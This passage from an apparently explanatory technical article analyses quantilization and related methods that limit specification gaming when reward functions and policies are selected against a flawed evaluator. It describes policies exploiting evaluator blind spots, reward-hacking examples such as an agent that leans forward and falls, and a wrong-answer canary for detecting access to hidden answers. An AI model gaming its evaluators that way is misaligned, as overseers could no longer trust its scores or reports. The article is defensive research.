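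Quantilization makes no action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the base distribution. With $q = 0.1$, the expected harm from hidden disasters is at most ten times what it would be under the base distribution. Taylor also proved that quantilization is optimal among strategies that keep expected harm within this limit.

In an objective search, the base distribution is the whole procedure of drawing a reward function and training a policy on it. In the earlier blind-spot example, one candidate in a thousand scored 10 but had a true value of −5. Suppose the designers train 1,000 candidates and pick one at random from the few with the highest scores.

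| Random choice among | Chance of the bad policy | Mean true value | Mean true value with no blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top scorer only | 63% | −2.3 | 2.3 |
| Top 10 | 10% | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Top 30 | 3% | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Top 100 | 1% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| All 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Choosing among the top 30 works best here, though it would lose about 30% of the value if the evaluator had no blind spot. Designers do not know the best cut-off in advance and cannot work it out from the scores. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that tightening the cut-off seems to improve performance while increasing the risk, until the method fails, possibly without warning.

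A shorter search gives similar protection. Picking the best of $n$ independent draws makes no candidate more than $n$ times as likely to be chosen as in a single draw, so the best of 10 has the same limit as a random choice from the top tenth. In this example, the best of 40 candidates has a mean true value of 1.27. Choosing at random among the top 30 of 1,000 raises it slightly, to 1.39, but takes 25 times as many training runs. Quantilization makes more sense when the trained candidates already exist.

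#### When the guarantee holds

Quantilization requires a base distribution in which disasters are rare. *When to use quantilization* argues that people may forget to list some failures when they write a reward function, but should rarely commit those failures when they demonstrate a task. Reward functions written by a language model offer less assurance, because training pushes each policy towards an extreme. If one in fifty of these reward functions trains a dangerous policy, choosing at random from the top-scoring tenth could select a dangerous policy 20% of the time. Random choice also doesn't help if every high-scoring policy has the same fault. On HumanoidBench, for example, human raters judged all nine of the high-scoring policies unnatural.

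Wahi's five-output example shows the same problem with a different kind of limit. When the evaluator overrated the common but worthless output, a method that could change the output probabilities only in a restricted way still raised the evaluator's score to 0.87 and cut the true value from 0.31 to 0.04.

Quantilization's guarantee also requires the evaluator's errors to lie mainly in one direction. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the value the score leaves out must have an upper limit. Otherwise, a huge hidden benefit in one action could offset a huge hidden cost in another, and the base distribution would look safe on average even though the quantilizer might pick the costly action.

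Repetition also weakens the guarantee. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and an adaptive objective search could have a similar problem. If each round selects from the top tenth of candidates and the next round's candidates inherit the flaws of those selected, the share of bad candidates could grow tenfold per round, from one in a thousand to 100% after three rounds.

Carey tested quantilization on three simulated tasks, using human demonstrations as the base. Each quantilizer learned to imitate the demonstrations that scored highest on a flawed proxy. In the hopping task, the proxy rewarded leaning forward, and an agent trained directly on it leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers achieved more of the true goal than the directly trained agents in all three tasks. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, with $q = 0.01$, and did somewhat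 worse in the other two. One of those two, the pinball task, was the only task to which the guarantee applied. Carey used quantilization to select demonstrations, so the results do not show how well it would work for choosing reward functions.

### Which failures each method addresses

| Method | Luck | Overfitting to the setup | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage | Corrects the estimate, and can change the choice if noise is unequal | No | Only if designers can estimate the evaluator's lasting errors |
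| Inverse reward design | No | Helps in new environments, but not with new learners | No, if the flaw affected the original tests |
| Reusable holdout and Ladder | Limit how much an adaptive search gains from it | No | No |
| Quantilization | Reduces the overestimate by selecting less strictly | No | Limits the chance of selecting rare exploits |

Designers can combine these methods, for example by using the Ladder during a search and choosing at random from the top candidates at the end. Finding an unknown blind spot still requires a held-out evaluator that measures something different. Wahi describes another check, a test case with a deliberately wrong reference answer. Ordinary reasoning should not produce that answer, so a system that gives it may have seen the hidden answers. A match is grounds for investigation but does not prove cheating, and the check would miss an exploit that never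 touches the answer key.
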